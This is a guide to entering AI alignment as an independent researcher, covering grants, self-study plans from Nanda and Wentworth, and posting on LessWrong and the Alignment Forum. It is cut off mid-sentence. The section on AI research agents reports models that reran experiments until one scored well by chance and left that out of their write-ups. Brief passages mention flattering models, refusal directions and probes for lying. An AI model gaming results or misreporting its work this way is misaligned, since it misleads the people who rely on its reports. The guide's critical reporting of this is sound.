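# Entering AI alignment through independent research: self-study, public writing and small grants

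## What the independent route is and why people take it

AI alignment research looks for technical ways to make AI systems do what people want them to do. In a 2023 career review, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls a system misaligned if it aims at things people do not want. Researchers in the field fear that a capable misaligned system could make and carry out plans that take away humanity's influence over the future. Some experiment on existing models, while others prove theorems or build mathematical frameworks that should hold for future systems. 80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2023, most of them in AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

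Independent researchers work outside those institutions. Some live on grants, some are self-employed in other ways and some earn nothing from the research, but no employer or supervisor assigns their research. Many start while still employed or enrolled in a doctoral programme.

John Wentworth's 2021 guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, which many later career guides link to, distinguishes two senses of "independent". In the narrow sense, it means self-employed, so the researcher alone has to work out what to do, what to put first and how to be useful to others. In the broader sense, it means having no template to follow, so the researcher must also write the research agenda. Someone who lives on a grant but works on a mentor's problem is independent only in the narrow sense. Wentworth says the guide is mainly about people who are independent in the broader sense.

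Independent researchers usually publish on LessWrong, a public forum where much alignment research first appears and readers debate it in the comments. The Alignment Forum is a linked site only for alignment research, where only approved members can post directly. For years, most of their funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, many to individuals, from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026 (Caleb Parikh, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, 2026).

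The grants come in two main types. An upskilling grant pays someone's living costs while they learn, and the funder does not expect a research result. A research grant pays for a stated project. In practice the two overlap. Oliver Habryka (2019), a manager of the LTFF, described a $10,000 grant to Joe Collman for a solo project under the guidance of David Krueger, an established researcher. The project was meant to help Collman learn the field and to explore a technique called AI safety via debate. Collman was independent in Wentworth's narrow sense but only partly in the broad one.

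MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a selective training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In 2022, when it was called SERI MATS, it lasted eight weeks, according to the LTFF's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers the fund's grants from the preceding sixteen months.

### John Wentworth's career

Wentworth's path shows the whole route, from an ordinary job to a research programme with its own funding. He was a data scientist who had never gone to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a doctoral programme. Before he left his job in late 2018, he was already writing on LessWrong and working on agency, the theory of systems that pursue goals. He then spent about a year trying different things.

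In 2019 Wentworth attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, and proposed research directions that its staff liked. He also posted his ideas regularly on the Alignment Forum. That November the LTFF gave him $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction. Habryka wrote that several alignment researchers had vouched for Wentworth, and that top researchers had engaged substantively with his posts, which was "one of the main reasons for this grant". Habryka's short note did not mention a degree or a published paper.

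The grant paid for *Abstraction 2020*, a series of a dozen or more LessWrong posts with titles such as "How to Throw Away Information in Causal DAGs". In April 2021 the fund gave another $35,000 to test what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The idea is roughly that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, so very different minds, human or artificial, will tend to arrive at the same concepts. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the maximum score, one scored it lower and one did not score it, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021). The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report (2021) lists a further $50,000 grant, which the fund recommended to a private donor instead of funding it directly.

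When Wentworth described the route in November 2021, he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. The two 2021 grants totaled $85,000, close to that figure, though they may not have covered the same twelve months. Self-employed people have to pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration, and Habryka later estimated that their pay should be 20 to 40 percent higher than a salary to make up for it. By that estimate, $90,000 was equivalent to a salary of roughly $64,000 to $75,000. 80,000 Hours cites median pay of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020.

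Since then he has supervised researchers at MATS and has kept to the same agenda, now with a collaborator, David Lorell. Their main result concerns what they call natural latents. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that accounts for what they do observe. Temperature in a gas is the standard example, and it meets two conditions:

- Once an observer knows the temperature, learning the state of one region of the gas tells them almost nothing more about a distant region.
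- The observer can estimate the temperature accurately from the rest of the gas after leaving out any one region.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. Suppose two models predict the gas equally well but use different internal concepts. If the second model contains any variable that makes distant regions independent of each other, that variable must include the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one model's concept will translate into the other's. They hope people will be able to use such guarantees to find concepts they understand inside an AI system, state a goal in those terms and direct the system's search towards it.

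People disagree about how far the work has got. Wentworth told Habryka in a 2023 dialogue, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, that the number of people who had usefully built on his technical work was "close to zero". In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he and Lorell call natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and say they are looking for the next one without knowing what it will look like. A commenter under that post, who had not followed the work closely since mid-2024, doubted that natural latents were much progress.

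Funders have continued to support Wentworth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research that Wentworth leads and $230,000 for research that Lorell leads, both from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The money goes through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Both sums are general support for research, so they do not translate directly into a salary, but Wentworth's is more than eight times his 2019 grant. He no longer works alone, but he still sets his own agenda, which is the kind of independence he cares about most.

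His career is a poor guide to how long the route takes or how often it works. He began with a broad technical education and some standing on the forum. He guesses that someone with the background he had in 2018 who already knew they wanted to enter the field could have done so in a few months. He adds that this background was "already well above zero".

### Reasons for going independent

In *Some advice on independent research* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who had been doing independent research alongside a doctorate for about a year, argues that people capable of working alone may still have no suitable job open to them. Independent research requires the ability to set an agenda, carry it out and catch one's own mistakes. Existing organisations often want to hire people who can do all that, but often they don't want the person's agenda, have no vacancy or won't employ people where they live.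 Hobbhahn also warns that people who can't yet do it will probably produce weak research alone, because nobody is there to teach them.

Sometimes no organisation works on the agenda a researcher wants to pursue. Hobbhahn gives Wentworth as a very good example. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment agendas, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on Wentworth's subject, so there are few jobs to apply for. Grants can keep such an agenda going because a funder need not share the researcher's view of what matters. In 2023, Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's alignment research, after several earlier grants. Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction Turner had taken for most of his career, but still rated the grants among the fund's best of recent years because Turner kept finding more in that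 direction than Habryka had expected. A manager inside an organisation could take the same attitude, but would also have to fit the work into a team's plans.

Other people could do the work they want inside an organisation but cannot or will not live near one. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay became independent because they did not want to move to another city, and few if any of the organisations that might have hired them took remote workers at the time. Hobbhahn also mentions people who want to work part-time because of family or other commitments.

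Other people take the independent route because they wanted a job and did not get one. Hobbhahn wrote in 2022 that organisations did not have enough positions for all the talented people who wanted them, and hoped that this would pass. 80,000 Hours also said that the roles were very hard to get, and that there were fewer in theoretical work than in empirical work.

Wentworth's main argument is that independence benefits the field as well as the researcher. He calls alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet agree on its basic problems, concepts or methods. He compares it to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. If nobody has the right concepts, finding them is part of the job, but people who join an established group tend to adopt its concepts along with its projects.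 The field therefore needs some researchers who are not committed to any existing programme, and a self-employed researcher is free to be one of them.

The argument is sound about what the field needs, but it gives much less reason to think that a particular newcomer will provide it. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, who says that people who set out to do something new mostly arrive at the obvious idea that others have already had. Wentworth's remedy is to bring in knowledge that others in the field lack, which in his case was systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. A newcomer who knows only some programming and some machine learning is in a weaker position. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay had tried to do something entirely original, lacked the background to tell what was new, and was discouraged for a long time afterwards, though the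 attempt did teach them something.

The argument is also stronger for theory than for experiments on current models, where newcomers can learn established methods and many more employers are hiring.

Wentworth also points to practical advantages. A grant application took him about a day, and he got a decision in about a month. He thought that many postgraduates and adjunct lecturers could earn more as independent alignment researchers than at their universities. This was in late 2021, when, by his account, the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. A year later the fund raised its bar because less money was available for this kind of work.

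### Choosing the route and falling back on it

These reasons apply to people in quite different positions, who can be told apart by whether they would take a suitable job if offered one. Wentworth writes his guide for readers who see charting their own course as "a very big upside, not a downside", and such people would turn down most jobs that came with a set research agenda.

Shimi, whose warning Wentworth quotes, received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 for a year of independent research. He had finished a doctorate in distributed computing in 2020 and had since written a number of posts on the Alignment Forum. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, explained that Shimi wanted to work at an organisation in the long run but was finding it particularly hard to get a position during the pandemic, so the grant would support him while he looked. Gleave normally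 set a high bar for long-term independent research, but he was more willing to fund Shimi, who already had research experience and received about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger at MIRI.

Many people fit neither description. The commenter who would not move had chosen a city, and might well have accepted a remote job. Hobbhahn was about to take six months away from a doctorate to do alignment research full-time, with a university place to go back to. People's own explanations are an imperfect guide, since someone turned down by every organisation may come to prefer working alone.

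What a person should aim for depends on how long they plan to stay independent. Hobbhahn thinks independent research is probably temporary for most people, who will work for half a year or so and then apply to organisations with their new skills. They need evidence that they understand the current state of their research area and can contribute to it. Someone who means to stay independent for years has to persuade funders instead, with a solid plan for those years and signs that they can carry it out. Hobbhahn also advises people to decide early how much of the time is for learning and how much is for producing new results, because many who ask about independent research turn out to want to understand and replicate existing work first.

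Hobbhahn worried about people who had not really chosen to work independently. He feared that if independent research became the standard answer whenever organisations had no room, some talented people would spend their time badly, and others would have a discouraging year alone and leave the field.

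## Learning the field alone

People who study alignment without a supervisor have to decide for themselves what to learn and when they know enough to attempt research. Two experienced researchers have published detailed methods. Neel Nanda's is for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, and learners who follow it start small research projects within a month. Wentworth's is for theoretical work and involves much more preparation.

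### Nanda's method for interpretability

Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and published his method in September 2025. It has three stages.

The first stage covers the basics and takes at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. The learner reviews linear algebra, writes a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch, and learns a few standard techniques well enough to code them. Nanda recommends ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, for most of this. He warns against reading papers for months before writing any code, and suggests skimming most papers and studying one or two closely.

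One of his exercises shows what the work is like. The learner has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small language model on them all, and records its activations at a middle layer. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives a direction, v. While the model writes new text, the learner changes each activation h to h + αv, where α is a number the learner chooses, and asks another model to rate how happy the text is. The learner gets the ratings the same day, and if they don't rise for any value of α, there is probably a mistake in the code.

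The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Nanda tells learners to borrow research questions, because learning to think of good ones takes a long time. They can repeat a published result and extend it slightly. One example is the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Testing this on another model is easy because the same data can be used, while looking for the direction behind another behaviour requires a new dataset. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. Every project ends with at least an hour's review of what went wrong.

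In the third stage, learners work on more ambitious questions in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint they review the work and decide whether to continue. Nanda's default is to switch to something else unless the project is going very well, so only projects that learners repeatedly choose to continue become long ones. Learners also start to generate their own ideas, at least twenty at a sitting, and to write up their results for other people.

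Nanda chose this order because people learn fastest when they find out quickly whether they were right. A programmer learns within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs. Learning when to abandon a project takes weeks, and learning to come up with good ideas takes months. He therefore leaves research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, until late. He says it comes much faster with a mentor.

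### Wentworth's method for theory

In his *Study Guide* (2021), Wentworth recommends studying a great deal, across many fields, to gain tools that other alignment researchers lack. After the usual technical foundations, his list includes causality, information theory, algorithms, game theory and control theory, as well as fields he draws on in his own work, such as biology and economics. He thinks the first encounter with a subject brings most of the benefit, because it teaches people what the subject can do and what to look up later. But some subjects need more study. He read three textbooks and took two courses on linear algebra, then took two more courses on linear systems.

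Wentworth's main technique is to keep a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. This gives practice in moving ideas between fields and helps identify tools that are very general but rarely useful, a category he thinks includes much of advanced mathematics. He also tells learners to look for things they could not model even in principle, then study whichever field has the tools to model them. Learners don't have to study all the subjects he lists. Each one adds something, and he suggests choosing those that bear on a problem the learner already cares about.

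The next step is to read about competing approaches to alignment. Wentworth recommends this in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* so that learners find out which strategies have already failed and pick up enough jargon to explain their own ideas. They can skim most approaches and read more about those closest to their interests. He suggests posting questions and attempted summaries as comments on LessWrong, where people often reply.

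Learners should then work out what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. The mathematician Richard Hamming made these two questions famous at Bell Labs. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is having no account of the main obstacles or of how their work would address them. He advises anyone who already has a broad technical background to "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes".

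One commenter on the *Study Guide* objected that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time, compared it to designing one's own doctorate, and recommended finding mentors instead. Another returned four years later and said they had studied much of what Wentworth lists. They had found it very useful for modelling the world but did not yet know whether it would help them improve the world.

### Why the methods differ

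An interpretability student can test an idea in an afternoon, as in the exercise with happy and sad prompts, but a theory student usually can't. A new definition of "agent" may be consistent and elegant but irrelevant to the systems people worry about, and its author may take years to notice. Wentworth's list of hard problems is a partial substitute for experiments, since a concept that helps with none of them is suspect. Comments from other researchers are another, but they arrive slowly and the researchers disagree with each other.

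The methods also differ because an interpretability student can learn a lot by answering a question borrowed from a recent paper. Wentworth's students have to find their own questions, so they need research taste earlier than Nanda's do.

Both men generalise from their own experience. Wentworth says that researchers' recommendations tend to match the paths they took, and that his guide is for people who want to do research like his. Nanda has taught many people, and reports that participants in his MATS group who were new to interpretability have often published at top conferences within a few months. But he selected those people and met them every week, so their success is weak evidence of how someone following the same steps alone would do.

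### A six-month plan

Lena, a hypothetical data analyst, writes Python at work, knows some statistics and has never studied interpretability. She works part-time and can study for 20 hours a week, or 520 hours over 26 weeks. In her plan, she converts Nanda's limits for full-time study into hours.

| Weeks | Hours | Work | Output | Test for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 160 | Linear algebra, a small transformer, four standard techniques | Working code for each technique | She can code one technique in five hours without AI help, and explain it |
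| 9–14 | 120 | Four mini-projects of about 30 hours each | A one-page review of each | At least two reached a clear answer, even a negative one |
| 15–20 | 120 | Two sprints of 60 hours each | A private write-up of each | One result beats the simplest alternative method |
| 21–24 | 80 | Extending the better sprint | Full results, including failed runs | The result holds on a second model |
| 25–26 | 40 | Writing up and getting comments | A public post with code | A reader who knows the field can restate the claim and finds no fatal error |

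The first test takes about as long as the three-to-five-hour coding assessment that MATS gives some applicants. If Lena fails it, she has two more weeks before she reaches Nanda's 200-hour limit. If she fails again, she should probably practise ordinary programming, or try another part of the field, before going further. If she passes but still feels unprepared, she should move on, because Nanda doesn't expect anyone to feel finished with the basics.

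For her first mini-project, she repeats the refusal result on a newer model. In the second, she trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe works on plain statements but fails on those containing "not". In the third, she tries to find a secret word that other researchers trained a model to conceal. She bases the fourth on the task Nanda set MATS applicants in 2025. They spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice, then sent him a write-up with a summary. Lena sends hers to someone who works in the field.

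In her first sprint, she investigates why the probe failed on "not". After 60 hours she has a better probe, but asking the model whether a statement is true works better than any probe she has built. She follows Nanda's default and switches. In her second sprint, she studies a model instructed to lie, where asking doesn't help. The probe detects many of the lies, so she spends the next four weeks testing it on a second model and on other kinds of lie.

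The second question also fits what large teams now want. Interpretability research moves quickly, and Nanda warns that newcomers often join a line of work just as others are leaving it. A few months after he published his method, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that his team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new focus on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lena should check such announcements before each sprint, but not during the basics, when she is only practising.

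If neither sprint produces a result that holds up, she can still write up the better one as a negative result. Nanda prefers a well-analysed negative result to a weakly supported positive one. She would then have a good idea of whether she likes the work and how quickly she improves, and she would still have her job.

Wentworth gives no timetable, so a theoretical version of the plan involves more guesswork. With the same 520 hours, Lena might spend the first two weeks working on one problem and writing down exactly where she got stuck. She would then study subjects that seemed useful for it, and return to the problem every month. By the third month she could post a comparison of two existing approaches, and by the sixth her own argument about which obstacle matters most. She would test each post by checking whether someone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. That test is weaker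 than comparing a probe with a simpler method, because she may not find a good critic, and the critic may be wrong.

### Learning first or starting a project at once

Some people think even a month of basics is too long to wait before starting a project. They argue that six months of extra mathematics produces nothing anyone else will use, so the field loses nothing if a learner spends those months on a project that fails. The learner also gets practice in planning research. They also say people learn a technique properly only when they need it. A learner can easily read a machine-learning paper, feel they have understood it, and discover the gaps only when they try to use the method.

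The main objection to starting a project and going back to a course when it gets too hard is that this works only for people who notice what they are missing, and beginners may not. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and some standard code silently caps those rewards. A beginner can spend weeks adjusting rewards to no effect and conclude that the idea was bad, when a good course would have covered the cap.

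Preparation can also become a way to put off starting. A recent graduate asked Nanda how long to spend choosing a research area before learning its basics. He answered that trying some of the basics was one of the best ways to choose, and that most people would learn more about whether the work suited them from a weekend project than from a lot of reading. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) summarizes similar advice from people at a conference in Oxford in September 2026 as "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reasoning was that newcomers need to change their minds quickly, and can only do so if they already hold some views.

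People who prefer to study first can still produce something others can check. Udell's *Math Upskilling Notes* (2022), posted on LessWrong, covers textbooks on set theory, linear algebra and probability, following Wentworth's reading list among others. Astral Codex Ten's more recent *The Story So Far* is a personal log of interpretability techniques, written to keep the jargon straight. Notes like these show whether someone has understood a subject, but give little sign of whether they can do research in it.

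For experimental work, the best compromise is probably to start early by repeating a published result. This gives the learner a real project from the beginning, and a hidden mistake shows up as a mismatch with the published result. Theory has fewer results that a beginner can repeat this way, so reading matters more. A learner who skips the reading may spend months on an idea whose flaws somebody explained years ago.

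### AI tutors and coding agents

Nanda already treated language models as essential in September 2025. He told learners to explain each technique to a model in their own words and ask for criticism. Because models tend to flatter, he suggested presenting the explanation as somebody else's. He also told learners to ask for exercises and to have one model check another's answers. When working through tutorials, he wanted them to use AI only as a tutor and write the code themselves. He considered AI coding tools essential for research, but advised rewriting by hand any important experiment that AI had mostly written.

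He expected this advice to become outdated quickly, and by early 2026 some learners were delegating much more. *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* is by someone who studies the subject as a side project. They pair each reading with an ARENA exercise but plan to have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the vast majority of the project's code. They want to feel the same ownership of the result as if they had typed every line. The project tests whether a mechanism that researchers find in a model on one prompt also operates on similar prompts. This is a good question for a learner because it comes from a problem that Anthropic's researchers had left open. However, the account describes a plan and offers no evidence yet that a learner who delegates this much code will understand the result.

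Established researchers have changed their habits too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher quoted by Willison (2026), describes getting a first answer to a research question from Claude Code with almost no human effort. Before, he would put together something clumsy himself or ask a student to run a quick test. This change helps people working alone, who never had a student to ask. But it also makes running quick tests for a senior researcher, once an obvious way for a beginner to help, less useful.

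### The skills a learner still needs

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the tools can't yet do. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging rented hardware and running hundreds of experiments. But the people who wrote the original papers, grading as if for a leading conference, rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

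The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents had trouble judging evidence. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours based on small experiments, then argued that no solution of that kind existed. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them among minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started over.

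*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human-designed method's gain, apparently by reusing earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. This appeared only in passing in Fable 5's write-up and not at all in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

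Both tests are small. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the team repeated one test with a different model and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models have similar weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any of the tasks. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

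Agents are therefore strongest at the skills Nanda teaches first, such as writing and debugging experiments, and weakest at those he leaves until later, such as deciding when to give up. Beginners still need to learn the coding, because noticing that a model has rerun an experiment until it got a good result by chance requires knowing how much results vary between runs, and people mostly learn that by running experiments. They also need to know the literature well enough to recognise an old method under a new name. Selection tests may require unaided work as well. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a test or form explicitly allows it.

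It makes sense for Lena to write the code herself for the first eight weeks and let an agent write most of it after that. She should still rebuild by hand the one experiment her conclusion depends on. She could use the time she saves for two or three extra mini-projects, and each would give her another chance to decide whether a result is real and whether to carry on.

She should also expect the boundary to move. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A learner could use such a list to decide what to practise, as long as the ratings are recent.

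People learning theory can now get one kind of feedback much faster, because AI agents can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a researcher at the startup Resolution used agents to formalise a deep theorem that the company hopes will help explain how neural networks generalise. The researcher and the agents drew up a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week. A student can use the same approach on a small scale to check whether a proof is correct, but still has to judge whether the theorem matters for alignment. The computing for the full project cost an estimated $135,000, four and a half times Wentworth's first grant.

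## Publishing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Lena's six-month plan ends with a public post. She has no research degree and no supervisor, so the post may be the first thing anyone in the field learns about her. Clear public writing is one of three kinds of evidence that can persuade a grantmaker, and Wentworth expects it to be the main one for newcomers.

### Getting past the moderators

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators review a new user's first post or comment before it goes live. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they look for posts that have a clear introduction, respond to what people on the site have written about the subject, and avoid basic errors of reasoning. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Moderators hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard, because so many people now join the site to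 write about it. They are also unenthusiastic about essays that people copy from their personal blogs without showing any interest in the site's other discussions.

Moderators with many posts to process have little time for each. One advised new authors to explain in about three sentences who the post is for and what its main point is, and to add the strongest piece of evidence if it fits.

People whose posts are rejected get some feedback, often a standard notice. One such notice explains that the site gets lots of AI essays every day, that most don't argue very clearly, and that moderators can't review them all thoroughly. Rejected posts go on a public page, so that other people can catch the moderators' mistakes. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators argue that this system should make newcomers less afraid to post, since it stops weak submissions from lowering the quality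 of the site. Newcomers who are still unsure can start in an open thread, where standards are much lower, and ask whether anyone has already written about their idea.

### Votes, karma and curation

Moderators also decide how prominent each post will be. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, a frontpage post should interest many of the site's readers, stay relevant for years, and try to explain rather than persuade. Other posts become personal blogposts, which are hidden by default from the homepage's list of latest posts. Lena's experiment would probably qualify for the frontpage, but an essay urging readers to support a new law probably would not.

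Readers then vote the post up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. An author's karma is the total for all their posts and comments. Users with more karma cast votes worth more points, and anyone can cast a strong vote, which counts for more. An ordinary vote is worth at most two points, so a score of 20 could come from ten experienced users or from a few strong votes. Hovering over the score shows how many people voted.

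The homepage ranks posts with the Hacker News formula, which weighs a post's score against its age, so a post that gets no early votes soon drops out of sight. The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

Moderators also curate about three posts a week, featuring them on the homepage and emailing them to subscribers. The mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and usually over half of them opened each email.

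### Reaching the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum shares a database with LessWrong, and everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. In 2021 the Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post directly and promote other people's work from LessWrong. *Welcome & FAQ!* says that non-members can either post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post, or submit it to the Alignment Forum. A submitted post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators decide within three days whether to accept it. If they reject it, they give at least a one-sentence explanation. They consider the reaction on LessWrong, so a post that several members are already discussing has a good chance of being accepted.

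Each promoted post has a second score, marked with the Greek letter omega, which counts only votes from people who can vote on the Alignment Forum. The post's author can reply to comments there without being a member.

Alignment Forum administrators may offer membership to people whose contributions on LessWrong are regularly good enough to promote, usually after several members have become excited about their work. Having a job in alignment is not enough to qualify. In November 2026, the forum's help page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still described membership this way and still recommended a reading list that commenters had called outdated years earlier because it included nothing on interpretability.

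People have complained that the membership process is opaque. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher describes working with Owen Shen on a post that summarized 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the researcher could not answer comments on it because they were not a member. They had tried several times to join, and the moderators had refused after a long process. Another user who was admitted asked why. An administrator replied that they had reviewed old applications before an event and approved three or four people. The administrator said people usually got in by writing comments that members promote, having a name the administrator recognized from alignment work, or attending the right event.

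In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, one of the forum's founders replied that almost all the researchers they consulted when setting it up had refused to take part in an open forum. The founder said the restrictions were almost the entire purpose of the forum for those researchers. Anyone could still comment on LessWrong, and the best comments would be promoted to the Alignment Forum.

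This is a good argument for a high bar, but not for vague criteria. The current rules do solve the researcher's immediate problem, since people can now answer comments on their promoted posts. Newcomers can probably ignore membership for the first year or two, because a promotion already shows that someone who knows the field thought the post was worth other researchers' time.

### What a useful post contains

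Because alignment researchers don't yet share a paradigm, an author can't assume that readers will see why a question matters. In his guide to independent research, Wentworth tells newcomers to explain which problems they consider central and why, how they arrived at their approach, and what success would look like. He also wants examples throughout, starting before the general explanation. Even technically trained readers often skip dense mathematics, and their training may be in a different subject.

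Lena's first draft opens with a definition of linear probes and a review of earlier papers. A better version would go in this order:

1. **An example.** A model under instructions to lie states that a closed bridge is open, and the probe flags the statement as false.
2. **The problem.** Asking a model whether a statement is true doesn't help if the model is lying.
3. **Why it matters.** People who rely on a model's reports need a way to check them that doesn't depend on its honesty.
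4. **The reasoning.** Lena's earlier probe was worse than simply asking the model, so she looked for a case where asking fails.
5. **The result.** She compares the probe with the simplest alternative on two models, and links to the code and the failed runs.
6. **The limits.** She tested only lies that the models had been told to tell, and a model that deceives people for other reasons may look different inside.

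The fourth part shows how Lena chooses what to work on, which a reader can't learn from the result alone. Many beginners would leave it out because it describes a failure. When a reader of Wentworth's guide planned to spend eight weeks on alignment and then apply for a grant, Wentworth said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results. He thought a write-up of the process would make a funder much less likely to reject a good applicant by mistake. He also suggests that theorists sketch a possible experiment and that experimenters sketch the theory behind their work.

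A useful post doesn't have to contain original research. When the Alignment Forum was new, its team asked 34 early users to rate from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. Clearer explanations and summaries of existing research scored 3.7, not far below new theory (4.4) and new machine-learning work (4.2), while general forecasting about advanced AI scored 2.2. The survey is small and old, but explaining other people's work is still a reasonable way to begin. One commenter, whose story Wentworth recommends in the guide, started with an introductory talk about the field. After their first original ideas turned out to be bad, they blogged about different ones in their free time for about a year before applying for a grant.

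### Why many posts get no reply

Many posts get no reply. Wentworth explains that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, partly because there are too many to read and partly because explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work. An author therefore learns little from silence, since the argument may have an obvious flaw or the right people may never have opened the post.

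Wentworth says people are much more likely to give their opinion if the author messages them to ask for it. When a post is public, each reader can assume that somebody else will answer. A message also lets the author ask about the post's weakest point. Lena could ask someone who wrote an earlier paper on probes whether her experiment really detects lies, or only detects that the model has been told to lie. An expert could answer that in a few minutes, but to answer "any thoughts?" they would have to read the whole post and find the problem themselves.

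She could also comment on the post her work builds on, even if that post is several years old. Few people will see the comment, but LessWrong can notify the post's author.

### Whose work the forum favours

A 50-year-old independent researcher, commenting on Wentworth's guide, thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could be described about equally well as a big tent that welcomes every new idea or as a place where alignment researchers who like particular problems and styles spend time together. The commenter warned newcomers that a good idea might attract little interest there, and that they shouldn't tie their self-worth to the forum.

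LessWrong openly prefers a certain way of thinking. It encourages new users to read the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. One defender of this preference would rather read interpretability research by people who know the Sequences, arguing that the work benefits from an understanding of probability, causality and the philosophy of science that many machine-learning researchers lack, and that it doesn't matter where people acquire it. This is a fair reason to value those skills, but an outsider who has them may still go unread if they write in a style the site's readers tend to skip. An experimenter in that position can submit to a machine-learning conference instead, but someone who writes informal arguments about future systems has fewer alternatives.

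Votes are also a poor measure of research quality. Readers can vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, but a post has only one score, so a weak argument can score well because its conclusion is popular. Voting power comes from karma earned on any subject, so the most powerful voters on a technical post may know nothing about its subject. Good prose also attracts votes. One user compared two of their own comments in the same thread and found that one written with the help of the language model Claude had 13 upvotes, while one written unaided had 1. That is only one pair, but a LessWrong moderator has seen clearly machine-written posts reach about 20 karma.

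This objection applies less to the omega score, because most of the people whose votes determine it know the field. Comments are often more informative than the score. Habryka cited researchers' engagement with the posts, not the posts' scores, when explaining Wentworth's first grant.

### Ideas that authors withhold

Some people worry that publishing their best ideas would also help companies build more powerful AI. A software developer who wanted to move into alignment described this problem on LessWrong. Funders and employers want evidence of ability, and the usual advice is to publish ideas. But the developer was most interested in Wentworth's work on abstraction, and feared that any good ideas they had there might also advance AI capabilities. They considered publishing notes on technical reading, but thought these would mostly show conscientiousness. A separate technical project would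 take time away from original research.

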